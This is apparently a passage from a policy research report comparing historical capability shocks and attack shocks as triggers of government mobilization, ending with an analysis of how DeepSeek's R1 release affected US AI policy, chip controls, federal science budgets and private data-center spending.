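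The planning began before Ke Jie's defeat. Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016), a notice dated September 1, reports that the science ministry had already commissioned the Chinese Academy of Engineering to draw up a strategy for leading in AI by 2030. That was less than six months after Lee Sedol's defeat and almost nine months before Ke Jie's, so if AlphaGo prompted the plan, it must have been through the match against Lee.

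But Chinese officials were interested in AI before either match. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) begins its list of national policies touching on AI with "Internet Plus", a State Council program of July 2015. A robotics plan appeared in April 2016, six weeks after Lee Sedol lost, so officials had probably written most of it beforehand. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) notes that Chinese technology firms had also invested heavily in AI well before the government set its targets.

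Ding's account of China's scientific "megaprojects", which receive substantial long-term funding, is harder to interpret. In July 2016, four months after AlphaGo's first victory, the government announced fifteen of them without including AI, so the victory had not made AI a top priority by then. The government added AI as the sixteenth in February 2017, within a year of the victory.

In 2016 Pan Yunhe, a senior member of the academy, argued for a new generation of AI. He wrote that AlphaGo's victory had shocked much of the media, but most of his argument concerned the spread of sensors and data and the demand for AI in Chinese industry, medicine and transport. He counted more than 330 Chinese cities building "intelligent city" systems.

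Others explain the plan through Chinese politics. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers describes it as "not a moonshot" but a product of central planning, with some passages included to placate parts of the bureaucracy. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster think the science ministry, which was losing influence, promoted the plan to stay relevant. American policy may also have mattered. Ding found that Chinese officials followed it closely, and the White House had published reports on AI in October 2016. AlphaGo probably gave the plan more urgency and attention, but China would likely have produced something similar within a few years even without it.

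The plan then caused alarm in Washington, partly because of inflated figures. MIT Technology Review describes a widely repeated claim that the Chinese government would be spending $70 billion on AI by 2020. An American general used the figure in a 2018 speech, but its origin is unknown. The think tank CNAS (2019) also put Chinese government spending "clearly in the tens of billions", noting that at least two regional governments had each committed 100 billion yuan, or about $15 billion.

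*Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019) estimated that China's public spending on AI research and development was a few billion dollars in 2018. Acharya and Arnold had low to moderate confidence in that figure, but were more confident that spending was not tens of billions a year. The Science & Technology Policy Institute, an American research center, found about $138 million for AI in three funding programs it examined. It thought government-backed investment funds might have invested up to $6 billion more in 2018, and concluded that nobody could credibly estimate the total.

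Some of this disagreement comes from counting different things, since a regional government's promise may cover many years and include private investment. Research spending of a few billion dollars would be around 0.03 percent of China's GDP, and not all of it was new. The plan's figure of 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion, was a target for the AI industry's output in 2030.

### Vaccines and shells

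Governments have moved money much faster in other recent emergencies. On March 6, 2020, less than seven weeks after doctors confirmed the first American case of Covid-19, President Donald Trump signed a supplemental appropriation of $8.3 billion. In May he announced Operation Warp Speed, a program to develop and buy vaccines. It had committed roughly $18 billion by the end of the year. Officials paid companies to build production lines and make doses before trials had finished, knowing that some of the money might be wasted. Regulators authorized the first vaccine on December 11.

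A virus is not a rival, so this was not a threat shock. The program also cost only about 0.08 percent of GDP, even though it is one of the most successful crash programs in American history. Years of earlier research on coronaviruses and the new type of vaccine made that low cost possible. Congress spent far more on pandemic relief, but most of that money replaced lost income and did not move workers and factories to a new purpose.

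Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022, was an attack shock. Three days later Chancellor Olaf Scholz promised the German armed forces a special fund of €100 billion, about 2.5 percent of Germany's annual GDP. Parliament approved it in June after amending the constitution. European Union members raised defense spending from about €214 billion in 2021 to €343 billion in 2024, or from 1.5 to 1.9 percent of GDP. Some of the increase only covered inflation, and European spending had been growing since the seizure of Crimea. In the United States, defense outlays stayed at about 3 percent of GDP, although investors had expected a large increase in contracts.

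Europe's shell production rose much more slowly than its defence budgets. In March 2023 EU governments promised Ukraine a million artillery rounds within twelve months and set aside €2 billion. They delivered about half by the deadline. The German company Rheinmetall began building a large shell plant in February 2024 and opened it in August 2025, three and a half years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The company did not expect the plant to reach full output until 2027.

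American factories had similar trouble. Before the war, they made about 14,000 of the standard 155-millimeter shells a month. In mid-2025 they made about 40,000 a month, but the Army had hoped to be close to 100,000 by then. Explosives and propellant were scarce, much as machine tools had been in 1940, and arms companies wanted long contracts before building new plants.

### A rough base rate

The table's last column shows the new money in a typical year as a share of GDP. For September 11 and Europe, it shows how much higher annual spending was after two and three years.

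| Alarm | Main response | Time to decision | Sum | Share of GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan's fifth-generation computers, 1981 | Strategic Computing | 2 years | $600 million over five years, as planned | 0.003% |
| Japan's lead in chips, 1986 | SEMATECH | 1 to 2 years | about $100 million a year | 0.002% |
| China's progress in clean energy, 2010 | Obama's speech | – | no surge | – |
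| Hypersonic test, 2021 | Larger research request | 5 months after the news | $0.9 billion a year, mostly on trend | 0.003% |
| Dependence on foreign chips, from 2020 | CHIPS Act | 26 months after the first bill | $52.7 billion over five years | 0.04% |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | China's AI plan | 16 months | perhaps a few billion dollars a year | about 0.03% of China's |
| September 11, 2001 | Emergency money, then larger defense budgets | 3 days | about $100 billion a year by 2003 | 0.9% |
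| Covid-19, 2020 | Vaccine program | under 7 weeks to first money | about $18 billion | 0.08% |
| Invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | European rearmament | 3 days to first pledge | €129 billion a year by 2024 | 0.7% of the EU's |

None of the six capability alarms at the top of the table led to a mobilization. The largest response, the CHIPS Act, was about a fifteenth the size of the response to Sputnik. Adding the Soviet atomic test, Sputnik and Yuri Gagarin's flight brings the total to nine cases. Only the last two contributed to new spending of more than half a percent of GDP a year, and none of the nine raised spending nearly as much as the Korean War did.

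Nine cases are too few for a precise estimate. Even if the true chance of a mobilization were 28 percent, nine alarms in a row would fail to produce one about one time in twenty. The cases are also not equally relevant. The two worries about chips developed gradually over years, and Sputnik and Gagarin's flight were successes by the same rival in the same field less than four years apart. Counting alarms that have since been forgotten would lower the rate further. A reasonable starting guess is that a new capability alarm has at most a one-in-five chance of leading to a program as large as Apollo, and less than a one-in-ten chance of leading to a mobilization.

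## What separates the shocks that led to mobilization from those that did not?

After the fall of France, Pearl Harbor and the invasion of South Korea, the United States raised annual defense spending by about nine percent of GDP or more. No capability shock has led to a rise of even one percent of GDP. The obvious difference is that the first three shocks were attacks, but the shocks also differed in who was president, what plans officials had ready, and how many workers and factories were idle. Several theories of politics suggest which of these differences should matter, although most of the theories were meant to explain something else.

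### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the idea of the policy window in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, drawing on interviews with people working on health and transportation in Washington. He described three "streams" that run more or less independently. In the problem stream, people notice that something is wrong. In the policy stream, experts and officials work out proposals, often years before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream includes elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. A large change can pass when all three streams come together.

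Attention to a problem rarely lasts long. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that it often shifts before officials can develop a solution from scratch, so someone needs to have prepared one in advance. Most opportunities for policy change pass unused. Proposals have the best chance if they are thoroughly worked out and easy to put into practice, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026).

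*Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) describes Kingdon's theory as one for situations in which people can see the same problem in different ways. People could treat Sputnik as a problem of missiles, schools or prestige, and many groups presented their proposals as the answer.

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied the events that open windows. In *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, he describes these "focusing events" as sudden, rare and harmful, and notes that they can also reveal future harms. An attack fits this description better than Sputnik, which hurt nobody but did point to a future danger from missiles. Birkland also requires that officials and the public learn of the event at almost the same time, so that officials can't handle it quietly. The Soviet atomic test doesn't meet this condition, because the White House knew about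 it for two weeks before Truman told the public.

Birkland found that earthquakes led to more sustained attention in Congress than hurricanes did, partly because scientists and engineers were already pressing for earthquake safety. Defense has unusually strong advocates in the armed services and their suppliers, so a lack of advocates is unlikely to explain why some military alarms led to little action.

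### Crises that leave government larger

In *Government Growth*, the economic historian Robert Higgs argues that governments expand in wars and depressions and shrink afterward, but not to their old size. He calls this the ratchet effect. His 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*, quoted in Lanke (2014), divides each episode into normality, expansion, maturity, retrenchment and a new normality. Total American government spending rose from 7.5 percent of GDP in 1913 to 12.1 percent in 1920 and 27 percent in 1960.

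Defense spending followed this pattern after both the Second World War and the Korean War. In 1947, its lowest postwar year, it was still more than 4 percent of national output, far more than before the war. The Moon program had a smaller lasting effect. NASA survived, but by 1975 its share of the federal budget had fallen to about 1 percent.

Higgs starts from crises in which government grew, so his theory can't explain why other alarms didn't lead to mobilization. But it helps explain why a second mobilization may be easier than the first. When Truman asked for economic controls in 1950, Congress and industry had lived with similar ones five years earlier.

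Higgs also separates the size of government from its scope, meaning the number of matters it tries to influence. The Social Security Act of 1935 widened the scope of the federal government about two decades before it had a major effect on spending. Sputnik also widened that scope, by bringing Washington into science teaching and civilian spaceflight. Comparing shocks only by spending therefore understates Sputnik's importance.

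### Officials who exaggerate

Whether an alarm succeeds may also depend on what officials do with it. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* defines threat inflation as speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger, which is possible without lying. For example, someone might warn a beginner on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches and tell true stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies, but leave out how unlikely an avalanche is in New Hampshire.

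American officials have a particular reason to exaggerate threats, because a sense of crisis helps them overcome the committees, agencies and branches of government that can block a new policy. But the Cato Institute concludes that alarmism "rarely works", and expects the response to depend on who gains and who pays. If a few groups gain a lot while everyone pays a little, the government will probably adopt an expensive response. If a few groups would pay heavily for a benefit spread over everyone, it may do almost nothing. When both the gains and the costs fall on small groups, those groups compete over the policy and the response is more balanced.

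This explains why alarms about defense are so common, but it doesn't explain their timing. Arms makers and the armed services stood to gain from a bigger budget in September 1949 just as they did in June 1950, and taxpayers would have paid for it both times. The Korean buildup also brought higher taxes and price controls, which made its cost more noticeable and should have made it harder to pass.

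The Cato Institute argues that officials mostly choose their policies first and then find a danger to justify them. Some of the evidence on NSC-68 supports this. Fordham cites a memo of August 26, 1949, in which Leon Keyserling told Truman that the economy could sustain whatever military spending was vital. The Soviet bomb test came three days later, so it can't have shaped his opinion. Louis Johnson is a strong counterexample, because he fought for small defense budgets until June 1950 but backed a larger army within two weeks of the invasion of South Korea.

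### Foreign threats and domestic conflict

Mark Zachary Taylor, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, asks why some countries innovate more than others. In an interview quoted by Georgia Tech, he said that new technology creates losers as well as winners, and that the losers use politics to slow it down. Taylor argues that governments overcome this resistance when foreign threats outweigh conflict at home. He calls the difference between the two "creative insecurity". *The Politics of Innovation* (2017), a review of his book of the same name, explains that a foreign threat pushes states to put domestic politics aside and support science and technology.

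Taylor (2018), in *IGL2018 Dinner keynote*, compared countries by the most serious kind of foreign conflict they faced between 1975 and 1995, on a scale from no military action through threats and displays of force to war. Countries facing more serious conflict had higher rates of innovation. This is only a correlation, and it concerns innovation over two decades rather than spending in the months after an alarm.

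Taylor's theory, applied to sudden alarms, suggests that mobilization is more likely when the political parties are not fighting each other. The parties were fighting in the spring of 1950. Fordham describes how Truman and Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, arranged to consult five leading Republican senators on foreign policy, then dropped the plan because a Democratic committee chairman objected. The State Department also invited members of Congress to informal evenings, but many conservative Republicans stayed away because they were accusing the department of harboring Communists. Congress was voting billions for defense a few months later, so the parties can come to agree after an attack rather than before it.

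### Seven conditions and six shocks

Between them, these theories suggest seven conditions that should make a mobilization more likely:

- A rival attacks someone, instead of only showing what it can do.
- The public learns of the event at once and can easily grasp it.
- Officials have a plan, with a rough cost, that Congress can fund.
- Money can buy a remedy, such as weapons or factories.
- The economy has idle workers and plants.
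- The president already wants to spend more.
- Both parties already support spending more.

The theories barely address idle resources. That condition comes from the experience of 1940 and from the argument among Truman's economic advisers about what the country could afford. The condition on the president and the parties concerns their willingness to spend before the shock. Almost any president looks willing to spend once a mobilization is under way, so only his earlier position can help explain why the mobilization happened.

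| Shock | Attack | Public event | Plan ready | Remedy money can buy | Idle resources | President already willing | Parties already agreed | Added annual spending, percent of GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fall of France, 1940 | yes | yes | partly | yes | many | yes | partly | about 9 by 1941 |
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | yes | yes | yes | yes | few | yes | partly | about 20 by 1943 |
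| Soviet bomb, 1949 | no | partly | no | partly | some | no | no | almost none |
| Invasion of South Korea, 1950 | yes | yes | partly | yes | few | disputed | no | about 9 by 1953 |
| Sputnik, 1957 | no | yes | partly | yes | some | no | no | at most 0.6 |
| Gagarin's flight, 1961 | no | yes | yes | yes | some | partly | partly | just over 0.5 by 1966 |

Some of these scores are open to argument. Before Pearl Harbor, the parties largely agreed on money for arms but not on entering the war. The United States could respond to the Soviet bomb by building a bigger one, but no amount of spending could restore its nuclear monopoly. Kennedy was already asking for larger forces when Gagarin flew, but he had put off a decision on the Apollo spacecraft. The figure for Pearl Harbor subtracts a rough estimate of the rearmament already under way, while the figure for France includes everything up to the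 end of 1941.

All but one of the shocks were fully public events, and in all but one, money could clearly buy a remedy. Because these two conditions hardly vary, the cases can't test whether they matter. Both may be necessary for mobilization, but historians may also pay less attention to alarms that lack them.

The United States mobilized after Pearl Harbor and the start of the Korean War, when it had few idle resources, and after Sputnik and Gagarin's flight, when it had more because both came during or just after recessions. The amount of idle resources seems to have affected how much civilians had to give up, but not whether the country mobilized.

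Having a finished plan does not predict the size of the response either. The Moon program had a plan ready, but the much larger Korean War buildup started from NSC-68, which included no cost estimates. Kingdon's theory better explains what the government bought than how much it spent, since NSC-68 and the plan behind the 1958 education act both shaped where the money went.

Whether the shock was an attack is the only factor that matches the outcomes exactly. All three attacks led to mobilization, while the three capability shocks led at most to specific programs and small budget increases. The president's wishes match almost as well, because the Soviet bomb and Sputnik both happened to come under presidents who were trying to hold spending down. A more willing president might have done much more in response to either.

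Korea and Gagarin's flight are the best cases for telling these two explanations apart. Even if Truman had privately accepted some rearmament before the invasion, he expected far less of it than he requested that summer. Kennedy was more willing to spend, but Gagarin's flight, a capability shock rather than an attack, still led to only one very large project. Both cases suggest that the attack mattered more than the president, but two cases are weak evidence.

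### Where the split between attacks and capabilities fails

Attacks do not reliably lead to mobilization. Germany invaded Poland in September 1939 and France eight months later. Both times, Roosevelt was president and the US economy had idle factories. Yet Ramey's defense news shock, which measures changes in expected military spending, is more than forty times as large for the second invasion as for the first. Americans had been counting on the French army to hold Germany back, and its defeat showed that they could not rely on it.

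The attacks of September 11, 2001, killed almost 3,000 people in the United States. Yet by 2003, the attacks and the invasion of Iraq had raised annual defense spending by only about 0.9 percent of GDP. Al-Qaeda had no fleet or air force that Americans needed to outbuild, so the government had no reason to convert car factories, though it could spend more on intelligence, airport security and military campaigns. This case shows why it is useful to consider whether money can buy a remedy, even though that condition hardly varies among the six older cases.

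Spending can also rise without a single shock to start it. Between 1978 and 1987, real American military purchases grew by about two-thirds. The increase began before Iranian militants took American hostages and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late 1979, although both events helped sustain it. Because the economy was growing too, the military's share of national output rose by only 1.7 percentage points over nine years, far less than in three years of the Korean War.

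The United States has shifted whole budgets when a rival with large forces attacked it, or attacked another country in a way that made Americans think their own defenses were inadequate. Attacks that did not change Americans' view of their own safety had much smaller effects.

The Korean case suggests a likely reason that attacks led to mobilization more readily than displays of capability did, which is that only an attack is evidence of a rival's intentions. Spending also rises after an attack because the war has to be paid for, but the fighting was a minor part of the cost of the Korean buildup.

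### How much can six cases show?

With only six cases, if three mobilizations came at random, the chance that they would follow exactly the three attacks is one in twenty. That figure overstates the evidence because the cases are not independent. France and Pearl Harbor belong to one war, and Sputnik and Gagarin's flight belong to one space race. Counting each pair once leaves four cases, two of them with attacks, and raises the chance of a perfect match to one in six.

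Trying several conditions makes a lucky match even more likely. If seven unrelated conditions each had a one-in-twenty chance of fitting perfectly, at least one would fit about 30 percent of the time.

The best reply is to examine how events unfolded within each case, as well as counting cases. Fordham does this through process tracing, which he takes from the political scientists Alexander George and Timothy McKeown. They require an explanation to account for the whole "stream of behavior through time" as well as the final outcome. If the invasion of South Korea caused the buildup, press forecasts should have jumped in the following weeks, opponents of spending should have changed their minds quickly, and officials should have begun to describe Soviet intentions differently. All three changes occurred, though any of them might not have.

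Process tracing doesn't settle every dispute. Historians still disagree about whether Truman had chosen rearmament before the invasion. The method also depends on what officials wrote down, and participants often describe a decision later in a way that flatters them.

Another objection is that anyone who knows how the cases ended can choose conditions that fit. Kingdon's theory is especially open to this. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, writes that its flexible concepts can be applied almost anywhere and that this is also its weakness. Once a law has passed, it is easy to say that a window was open. But Kingdon developed his ideas from health and transportation policy, so he did not design them to fit Korea or Sputnik. The distinction between attacks and capabilities fits the cases best, but it lacks this defense because it comes more from the history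 of these shocks than from any of the theories.

Other alarms only partly support this distinction. As it would predict, none of the six later capability alarms, from Japan's computers to AlphaGo, led to a mobilization. But the responses to three attacks, the invasion of Poland, the seizure of Crimea and September 11, were all much smaller than the mobilization that followed Korea. The record therefore gives good reason to expect little from a capability shock, but much less reason to expect an attack to lead to mobilization.

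All six cases are also American and fall within twenty-one years, and the Soviet Union was the main rival in four of them. The American experience may not apply to countries where fewer people can block a decision. The Cato Institute cites the political scientist Theodore Lowi, who thought the division of power in the United States makes its politics unusually prone to appeals to danger. A government that can act without winning over several committees may need less of a crisis to start spending.

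In 2022 Daniel Aum and Fei-Ling Wang tested Taylor's theory in China, using innovation policies and research spending instead of Taylor's patent measures. Georgia Tech's *What Drives China's Innovation Efforts in the Science and Technology Fields?* reports that China pushed harder for innovation when foreign threats outweighed domestic ones, but also when foreign threats receded. Aum and Wang concluded that ambition, as well as fear, can drive a government. Their example is a program that China launched in 2010 to take the lead in 20 emerging industries, many of which had no dominant foreign companies to displace.

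European countries raised their overall defense budgets after the invasion of a neighbor, Ukraine. This fits the American pattern, but by 2024 defense spending as a share of GDP had risen less than a twentieth as much in Europe as it did in the United States during the Korean War.

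## What did the release of DeepSeek's R1 change in American policy and spending?

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese company backed by a hedge fund, released R1, an AI model about as good at mathematics and science as the best American ones. Within a week, the release had become a capability shock, as politicians and investors came to believe that China was closer to the United States in AI than they had thought. Over the next two years, the federal government moved some existing science money to AI but added very little new money. The big technology companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, but they had made many of their plans before the shock.

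### What DeepSeek had done

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, on December 26, 2024. R1, which followed, was a version of V3 trained to reason, meaning that it works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model in September 2024 with an early version of o1.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, describes the training. DeepSeek's engineers first tried using only reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The resulting model reasoned well, but its writing was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, they began with thousands of examples of readable reasoning and then used reinforcement learning. Next they trained the model on the best of its own answers. A final round of reinforcement learning made it more helpful and less likely to produce harmful text.

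R1 scored about as well as o1 on tests of mathematics and science, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). It was also much cheaper, at $2.19 for a million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), while OpenAI charged $60 for the early version of o1. R1 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, but uses only 37 billion at a time, which keeps its running costs down. DeepSeek also released R1 as an open-weight model, so anyone with enough chips could run it without paying the company.

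The figure that attracted most attention was a training cost of $5.576 million, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives for V3 rather than R1. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours and calculated the cost at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The report states that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips. A later paper put the cost of R1's reinforcement learning at another $294,000.

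Stanford University's AI Index estimated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B cost $170 million to train, about thirty times DeepSeek's figure for V3. But the two figures rest on different methods. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares chip-hours instead, and reports that Llama took 30.84 million, eleven times as many as V3. At $2 an hour, Llama would have cost about $62 million. Meta also used better chips, so the gap in computing was somewhat wider than the gap in hours. DeepSeek reported its own figures, and some analysts doubted them.

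Costs had also been falling quickly across the industry. Tim Fist (2025), of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told a House science subcommittee in April that V3 cost about a tenth as much as equivalent American models developed eight months earlier, and that the cost of reaching a given level of performance normally falls about fourfold each year. At that rate, costs would fall by a factor of about two and a half in eight months, so V3 still cost roughly a quarter as much as a model on that trend. That gap is impressive, but much smaller than the thirtyfold gap in the headline figures.

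The chips DeepSeek used were also a surprise, because many people in Washington had assumed that export restrictions would keep Chinese companies well behind. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Nvidia designed the H800 to stay within the limits by slowing the connections between chips, and sold it in China until the US government banned those sales too in October 2023.

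### The alarm and the market

Both models and the $5.576 million figure were public before anyone outside the industry paid much attention. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) dates the peak of public interest to January 27, a week after R1's release. By then DeepSeek's phone app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American App Store.

That day Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent and the company lost about $590 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. Investors feared that if good models needed so little computing, demand for chips would be lower than they had expected. The losses were concentrated among chipmakers and other suppliers of AI computing. An index of semiconductor shares fell 9.1 percent, while the S&P 500 fell 1.5 percent. Meta, which buys huge numbers of chips, rose 1.9 percent. Taboga warns that companies were also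 reporting earnings at the time, so R1 may not account for all of these changes.

In January 2025, shareholders worried that American companies were about to spend too much on data centers, whereas after Sputnik, critics said the government had spent too little.

Nvidia's shares rose almost 9 percent the next day. They fell again in April, when new tariffs hit the whole market, but by late June they had reached a record high. Nvidia's revenue grew from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later.

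Taboga attributes this to the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of something in total once they can use it more efficiently. He estimates that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 7.49 trillion a year later. The share going to closed models from the four leading American companies fell only from 64 to 62 percent. By July 2026 weekly traffic had reached 58 trillion tokens and that share had dropped to 23 percent, but the four companies were still handling almost forty times as many tokens as in January 2025. The figures don't show how much of this growth came from lower prices, since models also became more capable and customers found more uses for them.

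### What people said about it

The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" on social media, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. On January 27, a week after DeepSeek released R1, the Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer repeated the phrase to the Senate in remarks printed in the *Congressional Record* as *Artificial Intelligence*. He said the country would fall behind if Congress did not lead the way, but he proposed no program or funding amount. The same day, President Trump told House Republicans that DeepSeek should be a wake-up call for American industry. He also called cheaper AI a positive development because companies could get the same results for less money.

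Several analysts rejected the comparison with Sputnik. In CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, Yasir Atalan pointed out that Chinese models still depended on American hardware and that each side kept building on the other's published work. He concluded that R1 was not a Sputnik moment "yet". *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, also denied that the release was a turning point.

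Fist called the Sputnik analogy powerful but "technically misleading". In his view, Sputnik was a dramatic leap, while DeepSeek's best work was about eight months behind the leading American models. The Soviets had also kept their technology secret and built it themselves, whereas DeepSeek gave its models away and relied on American chips and research.

The lag depends on which models you compare. Fist compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic, and estimated the gap from when each finished training. R1 came out only four months after the first public version of o1, although OpenAI had presumably finished o1 some time before releasing it. Adam Thierer (2025), of the R Street Institute, testified at the same hearing that China had caught up.

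Fist also overstates how big a leap Sputnik was, since the U.S. Army could have launched a satellite first. In both cases the rival had little or no real lead, and the shock came from learning that it was a serious competitor.

### Bans and chip controls

The quickest official responses cost almost nothing. Within weeks, Texas and several federal agencies had barred DeepSeek's app from government devices, and members of Congress were considering wider bans. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the April hearing, said the country could not let companies under Communist Party control have access to Americans' personal data, according to TechTarget. On January 23, four days before the alarm over R1, Trump had already ordered his staff to write a national AI plan.

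The main dispute was over chip controls. In April 2025 the administration required a license to sell China the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed to replace the H800. The same month, in a report on DeepSeek, a House committee on competition with China accused Nvidia of designing chips to skirt the controls. The committee also asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. DeepSeek's success may have helped bring about the April restriction, but in July the administration said it would approve H20 sales. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200.

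### The federal ledger

In May 2025, in his first budget request after R1's release, Trump asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation (NSF) by more than half for fiscal year 2026. The NSF funds much of the country's university research in computing. He also proposed cutting the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, by about 40 percent.

Congress rejected Trump's major budget cuts. Senate budget writers wanted to cut the NSF by 1 percent and House budget writers by 23 percent, according to the American Ceramic Society. The final agreement cut the agency's budget by 3.4 percent, from $9.06 billion to about $8.75 billion, and left its research account level (Mervis, 2026, *Congress set to reject Trump’s major budget cuts*). The NIH received a small increase.

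| Date | Step | Sum | New federal money? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Trump proposes the fiscal 2026 budget | NSF down 57%, NIH down about 40% | no, large cuts |
| July 2025 | Congress funds AI models for science at the Energy Department | $150 million | yes |
| November 2025 | Trump launches the Genesis Mission | no budget | no |
| By February 2026 | Congress completes the fiscal 2026 science budgets | NSF down 3.4%, NIH up $216 million | very little |
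| 2026 | Trump proposes the fiscal 2027 budget | renewed cuts, some of them deeper | no |
| July 2026 | Agencies commit money to the Genesis Mission | more than $5 billion | drawn from existing agencies |
| October 2026 | White House announces science initiatives | $6 billion, including $2.4 billion from companies | probably little |

The NIH figures in the table come from Granted AI's *The FY2026 Science Budget Is Signed*. The description of the fiscal 2027 request comes from ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. The $150 million was a small item in the July 2025 law that gave the armed forces $156 billion.

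Researchers also received less than the budgets suggest. In July 2026 members of Congress questioned Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about nearly $1 billion in National Science Foundation grants that the administration was holding up. According to the University of Washington, the foundation has terminated thousands of grants since 2025 and has had no Senate-confirmed director since April 2025.

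#### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the closest the government has come to a national AI program. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, ten months after the alarm over DeepSeek. Under the program, the Energy Department runs a shared platform that connects researchers with its supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools. The program aims to speed up research in many fields and eventually double the country's research and development output.

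The order did not include a budget. At the launch, an official quoted by Newswav said the government would use existing resources and expected to invest more later, with help from partners and Congress.

On July 22, 2026, Kratsios announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the Genesis Mission. More than 15 agencies would contribute, and the Energy Department had chosen 278 projects, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The mission's goals range from treatments for childhood cancer to faster design of nuclear weapon parts. Kratsios compared the mission to great American achievements "born of national mobilizations paired with the construction of new institutions".

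But the money was not new. According to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026), Kratsios told a House committee that it would come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal science funding was set to fall in 2027. *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* (Dahlkamp, 2026) described the announcement as part of a wider effort to steer science money toward AI. Such steering is fairly easy because the United States has no central research budget. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* explains that each agency plans its own. A president can therefore build a large "mission" by asking many agencies to count some of their projects toward it.

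Reallocated money can still matter, since a scientist benefits from a grant and supercomputer time whether or not Congress voted extra funds, and $5 billion is more than half the NSF's annual budget. But even if all $5 billion were new and agencies spent it in a single year, it would be less than 0.02 percent of GDP, compared with roughly 0.6 percent a year for the response to Sputnik.

The Genesis Mission is also hard to connect to DeepSeek. The July announcement promised to help win "the global race for AI" but mentioned neither DeepSeek nor China. The administration had wanted to promote AI since its first week in office, and it would probably have started a similar program even without R1.

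#### The October initiatives

On October 8, 2026, the White House announced another $6 billion in science initiatives. According to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of Oct 12, 2026* (2026), eleven companies had pledged $2.4 billion of this in computing credits and AI tools for the Genesis Mission. Nvidia promised $1 billion over five years, the chipmaker AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The federal items included a $100 million fellowship program for students who finish a doctorate in AI and science or engineering in four years.

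The companies' pledges give researchers new resources and cost the Treasury nothing. The other $3.6 billion could include new federal money only if Congress had appropriated it. The Atlantic Council's *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?* makes the same point about the strategy that Kratsios published in July, saying that unless Congress acts, agencies can pay for the new priorities only by taking money from something else. Most of the $3.6 billion is therefore probably existing money with a new purpose.

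The administration is trying to make the shift permanent. In July, Kratsios and the White House budget director told science agencies to build the new priorities into their fiscal year 2028 budget requests, AIP reported. That could change what agencies fund for years without raising their total budgets.

### The companies' plans

Private spending was much larger. The best way to look for R1's effect on it is to compare companies' plans from just before and just after January 27.

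| Company | Before January 27, 2025 | First statement after | Later change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | about $80 billion for the year to June 2025 | no change | – |
| Meta | $60 billion to $65 billion for 2025 | no change | $64 billion to $72 billion, in April |
| Alphabet | no figure for 2025; about $52 billion spent in 2024 | about $75 billion for 2025 | about $85 billion, in July |
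| Amazon | no figure for 2025; about $83 billion spent in 2024 | about $100 billion for 2025 | raised during the year |

The amounts are not fully comparable, because Microsoft's figure is for AI data centers while the others cover all capital expenditure. Microsoft and Meta give the clearest test of R1's effect on spending, because both had announced figures earlier in January. Both kept to them two days after the crash. Their executives evidently did not share the market's fear that cheaper models made data centers a bad investment.

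Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Amazon announced their spending plans on February 4 and 6. Both planned to spend much more than in 2024, and Alphabet's figure was well above what analysts had expected. But companies take months to plan data centers and order chips, so they must have settled most of these plans before January 27. DeepSeek could have contributed to the later increases, since a stronger competitor is a reason to spend more, but the companies mostly attributed them to demand for computing that exceeded their supply.

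Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and others to spend $500 billion on American data centers over four years, was also not a response to DeepSeek. Trump presented it at the White House on January 21, the day after R1's release but six days before the alarm, and the companies had already been negotiating for months.

The private buildup began before the alarm and continued after it. The alarm may have made the buildup easier to defend, because executives and officials could now present data centers as a way to stay ahead of China.

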